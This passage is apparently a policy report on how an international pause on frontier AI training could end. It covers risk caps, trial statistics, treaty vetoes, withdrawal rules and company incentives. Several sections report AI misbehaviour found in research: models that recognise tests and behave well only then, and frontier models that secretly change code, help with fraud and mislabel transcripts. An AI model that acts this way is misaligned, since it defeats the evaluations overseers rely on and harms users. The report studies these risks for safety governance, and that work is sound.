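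Wasil and colleagues propose that regulators set a numerical cap for each type of risk. Their examples are one in 100,000 for AI escaping human control and one in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They compare this with American nuclear regulation, which requires reactor designers to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

Unlike the nuclear figure, the AI figures do not specify a period of time. This matters because, if the cap of one in 100,000 applied to each model separately, a thousand models that each just met it could bring the total risk to about 1%. Developers would also need a list of the ways a disaster could happen, a probability for each, and some allowance for the ones they had missed. Nuclear engineers can estimate these probabilities from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have no equivalent data on what makes a model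 act against its users. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that governments would need staff who can check the developers' figures.

A cap can also determine how long a pause should last. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which research reduces the hazard exponentially during a pause, and the pause must be long enough to keep the hazard below the cap after development resumes. If resuming now would push the hazard to eight times the cap, and each year of research halves it, the pause would need to last three years, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. However, nobody has measured the hazard or how fast research reduces it.

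Anthropic grades these risks in words. In its August report it raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is, and admitted that its best task-based tests of whether AI can automate research had become too easy to be informative.

An outside review of Anthropic's previous report shows how hard these arguments are to judge. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, examined the company's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It concluded that the evidence was inadequate, but agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests. The parties to a pause would have to decide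 in advance whether a correct conclusion supported by a poor argument counts as a pass.

Feakins and colleagues raise the more basic objection that AI developers generally call a model safe to release because they tested the finished product and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also test their planes, but their confidence comes mainly from decisions made throughout the design. On this view, a proper safety case begins before development does. That would suit a pause quite well, because assessors could start examining the plan for a new model before anyone was allowed to train it.

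Company safety policies might provide a starting point. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that eight of twelve published policies included conditions for halting development. Finke hopes companies will make their existing requirements for releasing a model strong enough to use as conditions for ending a pause.

### What 30,000 clean trials would show

Suppose a treaty requires evidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 attempts. If the true failure rate were one in 10,000, the model would pass *n* independent trials with probability 0.9999ⁿ, which drops to 5% at about 30,000 trials. Researchers who saw no failures in 30,000 trials could therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below one in 10,000. If they saw one failure, they would need about 47,000 trials in total. To show that the rate was below one in 100,000, they would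 need about 300,000 trials with no failures.

These numbers are achievable. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model in a week. But a low failure rate can still mean many failures. For example, a model that handled ten million tasks a day and failed once in 10,000 would fail a thousand times a day.

An average also doesn't show what a determined attacker can do. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers made 695,000 attempts against an earlier set of filters and found 13 serious weaknesses. That is about one in 53,000, well within the treaty's limit, but an attacker who has found one weakness can use it repeatedly.

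The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the tested model is the one people will use. If researchers train a stronger model, it will have new weights, and the 30,000 trials will have tested only the old ones. Running another million trials on the old model would not show that the new one is safe.

### Evidence about models nobody has built

The central difficulty with any technical exit condition is that the main danger comes from systems nobody may build during the pause, so researchers have to extrapolate from weaker ones. A weak model may behave well only because it lacks the ability to do harm. If it never copies itself to an outside computer, it may be unwilling, or it may not know how. A stronger model could have the same inclinations and the skill to act on them.

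Models can also sometimes tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of the alignment tests. In the full review, METR (2026) added that there might be other kinds of undetected misbehaviour, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible".

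A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would produce no failures in 30,000 trials, or even in 30 million. According to Wasil and colleagues, experts expect more powerful systems to be better at recognising tests. If so, tests will become less reliable as models become more dangerous.

Developers already extrapolate from one model to the next. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) began its argument about sabotage with the company's experience of earlier models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had argued the year before that a similar assessment would also apply to future models within a specified scope. The steps between these models are fairly small, and a developer can check the prediction once the next model exists. But such assessments go out of date quickly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February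 to March 2026)* (2026), which examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with access to non-public information, predicted that AI agents operating without permission could become substantially harder to stop within months.

### Smaller steps and better use of existing models

Lifting the pause in stages is one way to address this problem, because researchers would only have to predict the behaviour of a model one step beyond those they had studied. Barnett and Scher similarly expect the range of permitted activities to widen as people understand AI better, and raise the possibility of an exception for one highly secure, monitored project.

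This would work well if problems appeared gradually and while they were still small enough to fix, but badly if a model gained the ability to deceive its testers within a single step, or if the first serious failure were one nobody could recover from. Scher and colleagues fear the latter. The steps may also be larger than they look, because algorithms keep improving between them. A tenfold increase in compute after five years of better methods could produce a much bigger jump in capability than the same increase today.

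The other reply is that researchers still have much to learn from the strongest models a pause would allow. In simulations reported in summer 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found frontier models secretly changing code, helping users commit fraud and mislabelling transcripts to influence later outcomes. A treaty could at least require solutions to failures like these before anyone trained a stronger model.

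Some of that work may go quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude autonomously trained other models and improved their scores on public benchmarks for all ten categories of alignment failure it tried, without making them less capable. Better scores don't prove that the underlying problems are fixed, but researchers could test the retrained models in new situations without building anything more powerful.

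Researchers could also use a pause to practise predicting how stronger models will behave. Wasil and colleagues describe an experiment in which OpenAI researchers tried to train GPT-4 to answer honestly under the supervision of a model the size of the much weaker GPT-2. The weak model stood in for human supervisors, and GPT-4 for an AI smarter than they are. Researchers could run many such experiments on existing models and record how often their predictions about the stronger one were correct. A good record would justify a small step beyond the current limit. It would be much weaker support for a leap to superintelligence, because in all of these experiments the people checking the answers would still understand the task better than the AI did.

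## Who should decide that a pause is over, and what if they disagree?

Someone has to declare that an exit condition has been met, however carefully negotiators word it. Suppose a treaty lets training resume once there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety. American and Chinese officials might read the same survey of researchers and disagree about whether that consensus exists. Better wording would help only a little. The outcome would depend on who has the authority to decide, how many of them must agree, and whether the pause continues while they argue.

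### Who could block an exit, and who could force one

The parties could keep the decision for themselves and require unanimity. That protects well against a false pass, but in a treaty with a hundred members, one government could hold up the restart to win an unrelated concession. If unanimity looks too unlikely, Finke suggests naming a subset of signatories whose agreement is enough. The remaining members could not then stop a restart they thought reckless.

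An expert council with a binding vote would take the decision away from governments. Finke expects them to see this as a loss of sovereignty, which would make them less likely to join. If the council only gave advice, governments would still need a rule for settling their own disagreements. A new international body raises the same problem, because its power depends on whether its staff decide or only propose.

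Each national regulator could decide when the pause ends for its own companies. This would work badly for a pause covering several countries, because the other regulators would probably follow the most permissive one.

| Who decides | Who could block an exit | Who could force one |
|---|---|---|
| All parties, unanimously | Any party | Nobody |
| A few leading states, unanimously | Any of those states | Those states together, over everyone else's objections |
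| Expert council with a binding vote | A majority of the council | A majority of the council |
| New international body | Its staff, or any government with a veto over them | Its staff, if no government can overrule them |
| National regulators | Each regulator, at home only | In practice, the first regulator to let its companies resume |

The wording of a condition can also create a veto by accident. Finke gives the example of a pause that ends only when a global AI project exists and a particular state belongs to it. That state could prolong the pause by refusing to join.

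Branches of the same government may also disagree about whether to end a pause. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, a law journal article, argues that Congress should have as much say in leaving an agreement as it had in joining. On that principle, a president could cancel a deal lawfully made without Congress, but would have to involve Congress in the decision to leave a treaty it had helped to approve. The legal form that American negotiators chose for a pause agreement would therefore affect who could later end the pause.

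### What happens while they disagree

If two states must both agree to any decision about a pause, the default alone determines what happens when they disagree. Suppose state A wants the pause to continue and state B wants it to end. If the pause expires unless both vote to renew it, B can end it by refusing, but if it continues unless both vote to lift it, the same disagreement keeps it in place because A can refuse.

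To see how large the effect can be, suppose the states review the pause once a year, and at each review each state has an independent 80% chance of wanting to keep it. Both want to keep it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so under the lapse rule the pause survives five reviews with probability 0.64⁵, or about 11%. Under the other rule, the pause ends only when both want it to end. This happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 at each review, so the pause survives all five with probability 0.96⁵, or about 82%. Real governments change their minds less often than this. If neither ever did, the survival probabilities would be 64% and 96%.

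Most of this gap comes from requiring unanimity. If an odd number of states all voted and a simple majority decided, the majority's choice would win under either default.

A lapse rule lets one impatient government end the pause even if AI is no less dangerous. Finke adds that a known expiry date gives interested parties a date around which to coordinate their lobbying. If the pause instead continues by default, it may outlast its purpose. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* warns that it is unclear whether some existing bans will ever end, unless enforcing them becomes infeasible. A government that cannot get out of the pause by voting may also violate it. Finke thinks violations become more likely when a treaty leaves its members too little sovereignty, so a pause that continues by default still needs good enforcement.

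### Finke's five-year plan

During Finke's five-year pause, a new organisation would draft exit conditions, which must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. The parties would have to approve the draft, and the organisation would later decide whether the conditions had been met. If the parties did not agree on a draft, they could only extend the pause by two years or let it end.

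Finke takes the idea of postponing the hard decisions from the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Its members were not yet sure which measures to adopt, so they committed to research first and accepted no binding limits on emissions. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that, so he would impose the limits immediately and postpone the exit conditions, partly because a few years under the limits would show how they affect safety research. He gives the parties the final say because some will fear AI more than others, and he expects their disagreement to rule out conditions that are far too lax or far too strict.

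That last argument seems optimistic, because Finke's plan allows the pause to lapse. B could reject every draft, refuse the extension and be free to train after five years, even if no one had shown that training was safe. A has no similar option, and might accept weak conditions rather than get none. Finke also doesn't specify what would happen if a two-year extension ended in another deadlock. However, governments unsure about the danger might sign a five-year commitment but refuse an open-ended one.

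Finke's withdrawal clause has a different purpose. It lets members respond to an outsider, so he set the notice period at four months, which is how long the fastest data-centre construction takes. A member that gave notice on the day an outsider broke ground could act as soon as the building was finished. With 12 months' notice, it would have to keep complying for another eight months. Finke would need a shorter period if construction became faster, and could accept a longer one if members could reliably predict or prevent an outsider's build-up of chips. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, he would leave the clause out.

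Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a 2010 study that Finke cites. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) summarises a theory that exit clauses encourage states to join by insuring them against changed circumstances, while long notice periods reassure them that others won't leave suddenly. Finke's clause insures members well but does little to reassure them. A member could use it to respond to a real outside threat or to get ahead of its partners.

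### A treaty with two vetoes

Scher and colleagues make nearly the opposite choices in their draft treaty.

| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Unlimited |
| Review | Before the five years run out | A conference every three years |
| Who can relax the limits | A new body, under conditions the parties have approved | The United States and China, by consensus |
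| Withdrawal | Extraordinary events, four months' notice | Extraordinary events, 12 months' notice, and the state gives up its large chip clusters |
| If nobody agrees | The pause ends | The pause continues |

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty whose Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could admit others later. Every other party could attend the review conferences and recommend amendments, but the council could ignore the recommendations, and its own amendments would bind everyone. The United States and China could therefore end the pause even if every other party objected, and either of them could keep it going indefinitely. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects who leads in AI and keeps the treaty quick to modify.

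A technical staff would do the daily work under a director-general. If waiting posed a security risk, the director-general could change the training limit at once, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the council approved it. So a tighter emergency limit would need the support of both governments to last, even though the treaty itself continues by default.

The draft looks weakest when the United States or China accuses the other of cheating. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it, after which the council could step in. But the council acts by consensus, so the accused government could apparently block a finding against itself. It could also veto a surprise inspection of its own sites. The other government could then give notice or take what the draft calls protective actions, which include military strikes on data centres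 as a last resort.

A state that wanted to leave would decide for itself whether extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. During the 12-month notice period, it would have to surrender or disable its chip-making equipment and every cluster larger than 16 H100s. It could still face protective actions after it left.

A government that leaves the pause to race would be unlikely to cooperate with any of this. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build, but they list stronger ones that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Manufacturers could also build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, which would apply a lapse rule to the hardware instead of the pause.

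The two notice periods differ so much because the plans deal with outsiders differently. Finke would release members so they could stay ahead of an outsider. Scher and colleagues would try to stop the outsider through export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, force, so their members have less need to leave quickly.

### If the treaty is silent

If negotiators could not agree on how a pause should end, they might leave the question out of the treaty. The default rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would then apply, and they favour continuing. All the parties together could end the treaty at any time (Article 54), but one state generally could not leave alone (Article 56). A state with an implied right to leave would have to give at least 12 months' notice (Article 56; FCDO, 1980).

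Under Article 62, a state may also leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do.

Finke thinks Article 62 would probably apply if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. This is doubtful because the article requires that nobody foresaw the change, and people have been warning about this outcome for years. Negotiators would almost certainly discuss it. A state also cannot invoke Article 62 because of a change that its own violation caused.

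The procedure is also slow enough that a company could build several data centres before it ends. A state invoking Article 62 must notify the other parties and normally wait at least three months for objections. If any party objects, they have 12 months to find a solution, after which any of them can request conciliation. Appointing the conciliators can take another four months, and they then have a year to produce a non-binding report.

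A serious violation by one party gives the others a faster way out. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the other party to a two-state treaty can suspend or terminate it. In a larger treaty, the remaining parties can do so if they are unanimous. A single state can suspend its own obligations if the violation radically changes every party's position, and a secret frontier training run might well qualify. But the accused state would presumably deny the violation, and the parties would again be arguing about who decides.

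### Why approval is harder than a halt

Deciding to halt AI development requires different institutions from deciding to continue it. Writing in a personal capacity, Carlsmith (2026) of Anthropic distinguishes "red-lighting", which simply halts further progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough (*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*). Inspectors enforcing a halt mainly need to know that nobody is training a forbidden model, but to approve a new model they need to know how its developer plans to build it.

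Within one country, a company could give its safety case to a government regulator, trade secrets included, and the regulator could assess it without passing anything to competitors. Rival countries have no such neutral party. Carlsmith expects the United States would assume that any algorithm it submitted to an international body would leak immediately if the body had Chinese staff, or staff who might secretly work for China. Secret projects could then use the leaked methods, which would shorten the time the pause could safely last. The leading country would also give up its lead in algorithms, which Carlsmith thinks its security agencies would find very hard to accept.

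Scher and colleagues' rules for medium-sized training runs show how much access such a body would need. A developer would submit all its training code and give supervised access to all its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. Governments might tolerate this for models well below the frontier, built with methods from an approved list. They would find it much harder to accept for the first new frontier model after a pause, which most needs checking.

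Carlsmith also worries about concentrated power. America's aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any, and manufacturers still compete. He thinks regulators and developers would be much harder to keep separate internationally. Governments might pool their secrets in a single project, or rely on one dominant country to enforce the rules. A country that restrained its rivals without letting them apply for approval would avoid most of the problem of shared secrets, but would gain even more power. Carlsmith suggests spreading oversight across several independent bodies and giving them expiry dates so that they do not become entrenched.

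He thinks a halt with no route to approval would be a serious mistake, though it might still be worthwhile if the danger were extreme enough. He doubts that governments could maintain a halt for decades, and thinks they are less likely to adopt one without a plan for what comes next. He raises the possibility that AI-assisted inspection or more neutral evaluators might reduce the need to share secrets.

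### Raising the limit in steps

Carlsmith would rather have a check at each new level of development than a single moment when the pause ends and the old race resumes. The restraints would stay in force after each check. He would also let the standards change if unapproved projects were catching up.

A compute limit offers a simple way to do this. Suppose the limit starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure in Scher and colleagues' draft. After a successful check, the parties raise it to 10²⁵. Developers train models up to the new limit while inspectors watch, and testers study the results before any vote on raising it to 10²⁶. After three steps, the limit is a thousand times its starting level.

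A false pass at one step would permit only a tenfold increase, and the parties could refuse the next one. But they could not easily undo a step, because the new models would already exist. Every step also gives a government with a veto another chance to block progress or demand something in return.

A fixed compute limit allows more capable AI over time if the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer using 10²⁴ FLOP after two years could match what would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ at the start, which is nearly the same as raising the limit tenfold without a vote. Scher and colleagues would ban much of the research responsible, but to the extent that the ban failed, someone would have to lower the limit. Under their rules either government could veto that, so a government that wanted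 a looser pause could get one by blocking every reduction.

The parties could prevent this by writing into the treaty a yearly reduction that takes effect automatically unless they agree to cancel it. Carlsmith similarly suggests compute rules that become stricter over time.

Finke hopes that governments could eventually restrict dangerous abilities directly, for example by banning any AI that can copy itself without human help. A ban that accurately covered only dangerous systems would never need relaxing, so nobody would have to decide when to end it. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to set limits by ability, but chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

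## How do exit conditions change what companies and states do during a pause?

Companies and governments would start responding to the rules for ending a pause before the pause began. A government deciding whether to join would want to know how it could leave. Once the pause was in force, companies would spend money where the exit rules made it most profitable, which might be on safety research but also on preparing the next training run or lobbying.

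### Why a way out makes joining easier

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to model two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Their choice depends on the gap between their capabilities, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from uncontrolled AI and technological uncertainty. All four could change during a pause, so a government with good reasons to join might later have good reasons to leave.

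An exit clause insures against this, which should make states more willing to join. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, argues that it also lets them accept deeper commitments. The drawback is that a state expecting its partners to leave has less reason to invest in complying.

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) found exit clauses in 60% of a random sample of 142 treaties, but in fewer than half of the security agreements, according to Helfer. Treaties whose members are tempted to cheat tended to have longer notice periods. Members of an AI pause would be tempted to cheat, so Scher and colleagues' 12-month notice period fits the pattern better than Finke's four-month one.

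That evidence is about what negotiators choose. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, used 619 environmental agreements to test whether withdrawal clauses attract members. Between 2004 and 2014, the odds that a state would sign were more than ten times higher if the notice period was over 12 months than if it was exactly 12. But only about 2% of the agreements had notice periods that long, and the relationship was reversed between 1994 and 2004. The theory is plausible, but these results are weak support for it.

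A limited term can also reassure hesitant states. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2016) reports that the typical international agreement has a limited term, as do over 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) argues that a limited term works best when nobody can predict how the benefits of cooperation will change.

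Her main example is the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which set export quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while African countries with growing harvests wanted room to expand. Both groups could accept quotas they would soon renegotiate. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the 1962 agreement to 30.8% in the 1983 one.

AI is at least as unpredictable as the coffee market, so states would probably find a fixed-term pause easiest to join. However, when a coffee agreement lapses, a new one can mostly repair the damage. If an AI pause lapsed too early, someone might train a model that no one could control.

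### What pays during a pause

Suppose a company has a spare budget and can spend it on only one thing over the next two years. All the figures in this example are assumed, to show how the incentives work:

- Permission to resume training within two years is worth $1 billion to the company.
- If training does resume, being ready to start at once is worth another $200 million.
- Without any effort by the company, the chance of resuming within two years is 90% with a known date (the parties might extend the pause), 40% with a safety condition and 10% with no stated end.
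- Safety research raises that chance by 0, 10 and 1 percentage points respectively, and lobbying raises it by 8, 6 and 5.

| Use of the budget | Known date | Safety condition | No stated end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | $0 | **$100 million** | $10 million |
| Preparing the next training run | **$180 million** | $80 million | $20 million |
| Lobbying | $80 million | $60 million | **$50 million** |

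If the pause has a known end date, the company does best by preparing, because it will almost certainly get to use the preparation. Preparation would probably go to waste if no end is stated, so the company does best by trying to persuade whoever can lift the pause. Safety research is the best choice only when the pause ends on a safety condition, and then only by a small margin. If research raised the chance of resuming by 7 percentage points instead of 10, the company would prepare. If lobbyists could raise it by 11 points by getting the test made easier, the company would hire them.

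Governments would face similar choices with more money at stake. If the pause had a known end date, a state might build power stations and data centres. If the pause ended only when a safety condition was met, the state could fund research or press for a lenient interpretation of the results. If the pause had no stated end, the state would have more reason to consider leaving it.

Companies would also care about who else gets to resume. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. The model measures that risk as a cumulative hazard, where 0.01 means a chance of about 1%. A lab deciding alone accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.083. If one rule slows all three labs equally, the month is jointly worthwhile for them if it lowers the hazard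 by at least 0.0025.

A company would have much more to gain from an exemption for itself than from an earlier end to the pause for everyone, mostly because the three labs are competing for a prize. Finishing a month early improves a lab's odds of winning unless the other two do the same. The company's lobbyists would therefore probably ask for an exemption.

### Who would do the safety research?

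An industry-wide safety condition creates a free-rider problem, because if one company's research meets the condition, rivals that paid nothing for the research can resume too.

Suppose there are four such companies, and research by one of them would raise the chance of resuming by 3 percentage points. The research would be worth $30 million to each company, or $120 million in total. But the company that did it would get only $30 million of that, and it could earn $80 million by preparing its next training run instead. All four companies would therefore choose to prepare.

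Even if the research added 10 points, each company would prefer a rival to do it. The company that did the research would gain $100 million from the better chance of resuming. A rival that spent its budget on preparation would gain the same $100 million, plus another $100 million for being ready to start (half of $200 million, since the chance of resuming is now 50%). Each company might therefore wait for another to go first.

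AI companies already have this problem to some extent. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supplier of language models and the competing firms that build products on them. In this model, the supplier may underinvest in safety because it isn't fully paid for the benefits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, which also weakens companies' incentives to prevent them.

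A safety condition might still help even if no company could bring the exit nearer. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can race, slow down or pause while safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed, whatever they do. In the simplest version, the companies can sustain restraint if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Here λ is the rate at which disasters happen once AI has advanced beyond safety knowledge, and g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Companies are more willing to wait when safety is progressing quickly. With α = 2 and β = 1, restraint requires a λ of at least 0.5 if g is 0.5, but only 0.1 if g is 0.9. Restraint is still not guaranteed, because racing is also stable in part of the range that allows restraint.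 There, each company will race if it expects the other to.

The simplest remedy for free-riding is a levy. In the example with 3 points, each of the four companies could pay $20 million into a fund, which would pay $80 million to whichever one did the research. That company would end up with $90 million, more than it could earn by preparing, and the other three would each be $10 million better off. Governments could also pay for the research.

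Another remedy is to let a company resume first once it shows that its AI model is safe. In Gan's model, a three-month head start over two equally matched rivals would raise a company's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 38%, and a year's head start would raise it to 55%. That would reward companies for showing their models are safe, but it would also bring back the race the pause was meant to stop. Companies would hurry through safety work and might withhold useful methods from rivals.

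A third option is to make preparation less valuable. Gan finds that if every lab immediately published what it learned about making AI more capable, no lab could get ahead and all of them would slow to the pace they jointly prefer. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

### Gaming the exit

Finke expects companies to put substantial effort into satisfying an exit condition, regardless of what it was meant to achieve. They could tune a model to test questions they already knew, or keep submitting versions until one passed by chance. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a test, and a company submits 20 versions whose results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Inspectors would need to write new questions for each attempt and count the failures as well as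 the pass.

Expert panels would be open to a different kind of pressure. If a panel of nine were split five to four against resuming, a government that could replace one member of the majority could reverse the result. Researchers disagree enough about the danger that the government could find a respected expert who already held the view it wanted, so it wouldn't need to bribe anyone.

A fixed date is hard to fake, but companies can prepare for it. Finke points out that developers confident that the pause would lapse could use the time to prepare for a bigger effort afterwards. They could buy chips, hire researchers, collect data and plan the training run in detail. Gan assumes that a lab's compute doubles every six months even while it pauses, which would multiply it by 16 in two years. The parties might have to tighten the limits to prevent this buildup, which Finke notes would make the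 agreement harder to enforce.

People who want the pause to continue could also cheat. For example, if the pause can end only after a period without incidents, they could stage one. Investigators could reduce this risk by establishing who was responsible for an incident before counting it.

Opponents of resuming could also keep raising the standard. After researchers solved one problem, a government might announce that a different problem had always mattered more. This is hard to police because researchers do discover new kinds of failure, so the government might be right. Negotiators could require supporters of a stricter test to produce evidence that nobody had when the parties agreed on the old one. This would be harder for a government that was merely stalling than for an honest one, which could usually meet the requirement.

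### Who gains from a long pause?

Current leaders might benefit from a long pause. A company with the best model could keep selling it without paying to train a successor, and no competitor could legally overtake it. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. But a leader could lose from a long pause if its investors had paid for better models that it was no longer allowed to build.

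A complete freeze on training new models keeps companies in their current order. A compute cap lets followers train up to the limit and gradually catch up with a leader that has already reached it. A leader would therefore tend to prefer a freeze, while a follower would tend to prefer a cap.

States would probably divide in the same way. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months. Chinese officials could see an open-ended freeze as a way to make that lead permanent, much as fixed quotas would have favoured Brazil and Colombia. China might be more willing to sign if it knew when it could renegotiate.

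Other people could also come to benefit from delay. The staff of a new inspection agency would lose their jobs if the pause ended for good, and workers who could lose their jobs to stronger AI would have good reason to oppose a restart. Even honest people in both groups could judge the evidence for resuming more harshly than the evidence for waiting.

### Can the parties bind themselves?

A condition has little force if the parties can rewrite it when they dislike the result. When a pause starts, nobody knows which company will be ready first when it ends, so governments can agree on a strict test without much dispute. Five years later, they would know who would gain from an easier test. No treaty can stop all its parties from changing it together, so a condition mainly protects them against a single party that wants to end the pause early.

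A powerful member might get its way just by threatening to leave. Helfer describes how the United States used this tactic against the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s. Its withdrawals and threats to withdraw put the organisations' funding at risk, and it rejoined after the other members had changed their behaviour. During an AI pause, the United States or China could threaten to leave unless the others agreed to an easier test for ending it. The other members might decide that a weak condition was better than no pause.

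Negotiators can make withdrawal harder by adding a waiting period before any party may give notice. Peacock and colleagues explain that under the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, a state had to wait three years and then give a year's notice. The parties to a pause could also agree that changes to a test would apply only after the next scheduled check, so that nobody could make a test easier just to pass it that year.

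Voluntary promises by companies are weaker still. Anthropic, for example, loosened its own pause pledge in 2026. In September of that year, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. In his model, a voluntary promise to slow down would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

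Koremenos argues that a short commitment can be more credible than a long one, because every party can expect to want to keep it until it ends. She thinks this is why the coffee agreement held. A series of short pauses might work the same way, as long as every government kept agreeing to renew.

### The case for leaving the conditions vague

Some people would deliberately leave the exit conditions open. In *What's in a Pause?* (2023), David Manheim argues that technology would quickly outpace any fixed policy. He would first set up an institution with the power to ban dangerous kinds of AI. Each ban would be indefinite, but experts would help the institution relax the rules for one type of system at a time, as they came to agree that it was safe.

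Leaving the exit conditions undecided when a pause begins has other advantages. Companies can't train a model to pass a test that doesn't exist yet, and governments that fear different dangers can sign the same text. Nobody would have to keep applying a threshold that experts chose years earlier, when they knew less.

The drawback of leaving the end of a pause undefined is that companies would focus on lobbying the people who decide when it ends. In the worked example, lobbying was most worthwhile when the pause had no stated end. Safety researchers would not know what they had to demonstrate, and a company that funded their work could not be sure it would count toward ending the pause.

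Koremenos also warns that a state may accept a permanent treaty because its terms are too vague to require much. She thinks this is true of many human rights agreements the United States has ratified. The comparison is imperfect, because a pause could state precisely what training it forbids and still have a vague exit. But a government might sign such a pause quickly because it expected to argue its way out later.

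Negotiators may also have less time to fill in the details than they expect. Carlsmith accepts that governments could focus first on stopping development and work out later how to approve new systems. But he thinks approval might become urgent quite quickly if they could not keep the halt fully effective for long. Officials would then have to write the conditions while developers outside the pause were catching up.

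Negotiators could avoid some of this by deciding early what developers must demonstrate and who will judge it, while keeping the specific tests secret. For example, companies would know that a model must not deceive its users, but not which situations inspectors would test it in. The inspectors could update those situations as AI changed, but they would have no authority to drop the requirement just because a government was in a hurry.

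## Why does a pause become harder to hold as it goes on?

An exit condition is useful only if the pause lasts long enough for someone to meet it, and a pause becomes harder to hold over time. Factories keep making chips, and researchers keep finding methods that need fewer of them. A government that started cheating two years into a pause could therefore advance faster than one that cheated at the start, and its rivals would have less time to respond. Gan models this for two countries, a leader and a follower, and works out when an agreement between them would stop being worth keeping. The date depends heavily on numbers he assumed.

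### How a follower catches up

The follower in Gan's model does its own research and also learns from the leader, which he calls diffusion. Diffusion is fast while the follower is far behind, because there is a lot to learn, and slows as the gap closes. If the leader halts, the follower catches up in T* months:

T* = (1/d) ln(1 + dG/a)

Here G is the gap in capability when the leader halts, d is the fixed share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, a is the fixed monthly progress from the follower's own research, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula comes from the follower's speed, which starts at a + dG and falls toward a as the gap closes.

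Suppose the gap is 30 units, the follower's research adds 1 unit a month and diffusion closes 13% of the gap each month. The follower starts by gaining 1 + 3.9 = 4.9 units a month, but diffusion adds less as the gap shrinks. After six months, about 10 units remain and the follower is gaining little more than 2 units a month. Catching up takes ln(4.9)/0.13, or about 12 months, which is about twice as long as it would take at the starting speed.

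Gan uses a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. These figures imply that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, though nobody has measured that share. In the simple formula, the share would be 58% with an eight-month lead and 94% with a four-month lead.

### Why the response window shrinks

While both countries comply, the gap between them stays the same, but their compute keeps growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a secret programme launched a year later would do its own research twice as fast.

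In the example above, a follower that broke out after one year would add 2 units a month from its own research and catch up in ln(1 + 3.9/2)/0.13, or 8.3 months. After two years, it would add 4 units a month and catch up in 5.2 months. In Gan's full model, where research also speeds up during the catch-up, the catch-up takes 12 months if the follower breaks out at the start, 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

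The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time it needs to restart its own programme. Inspectors who needed ten months to discover a breakout would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, even though the visible lead had not changed. Gan therefore suggests that a long agreement should require faster detection as it goes on.

### What each country gains by pausing

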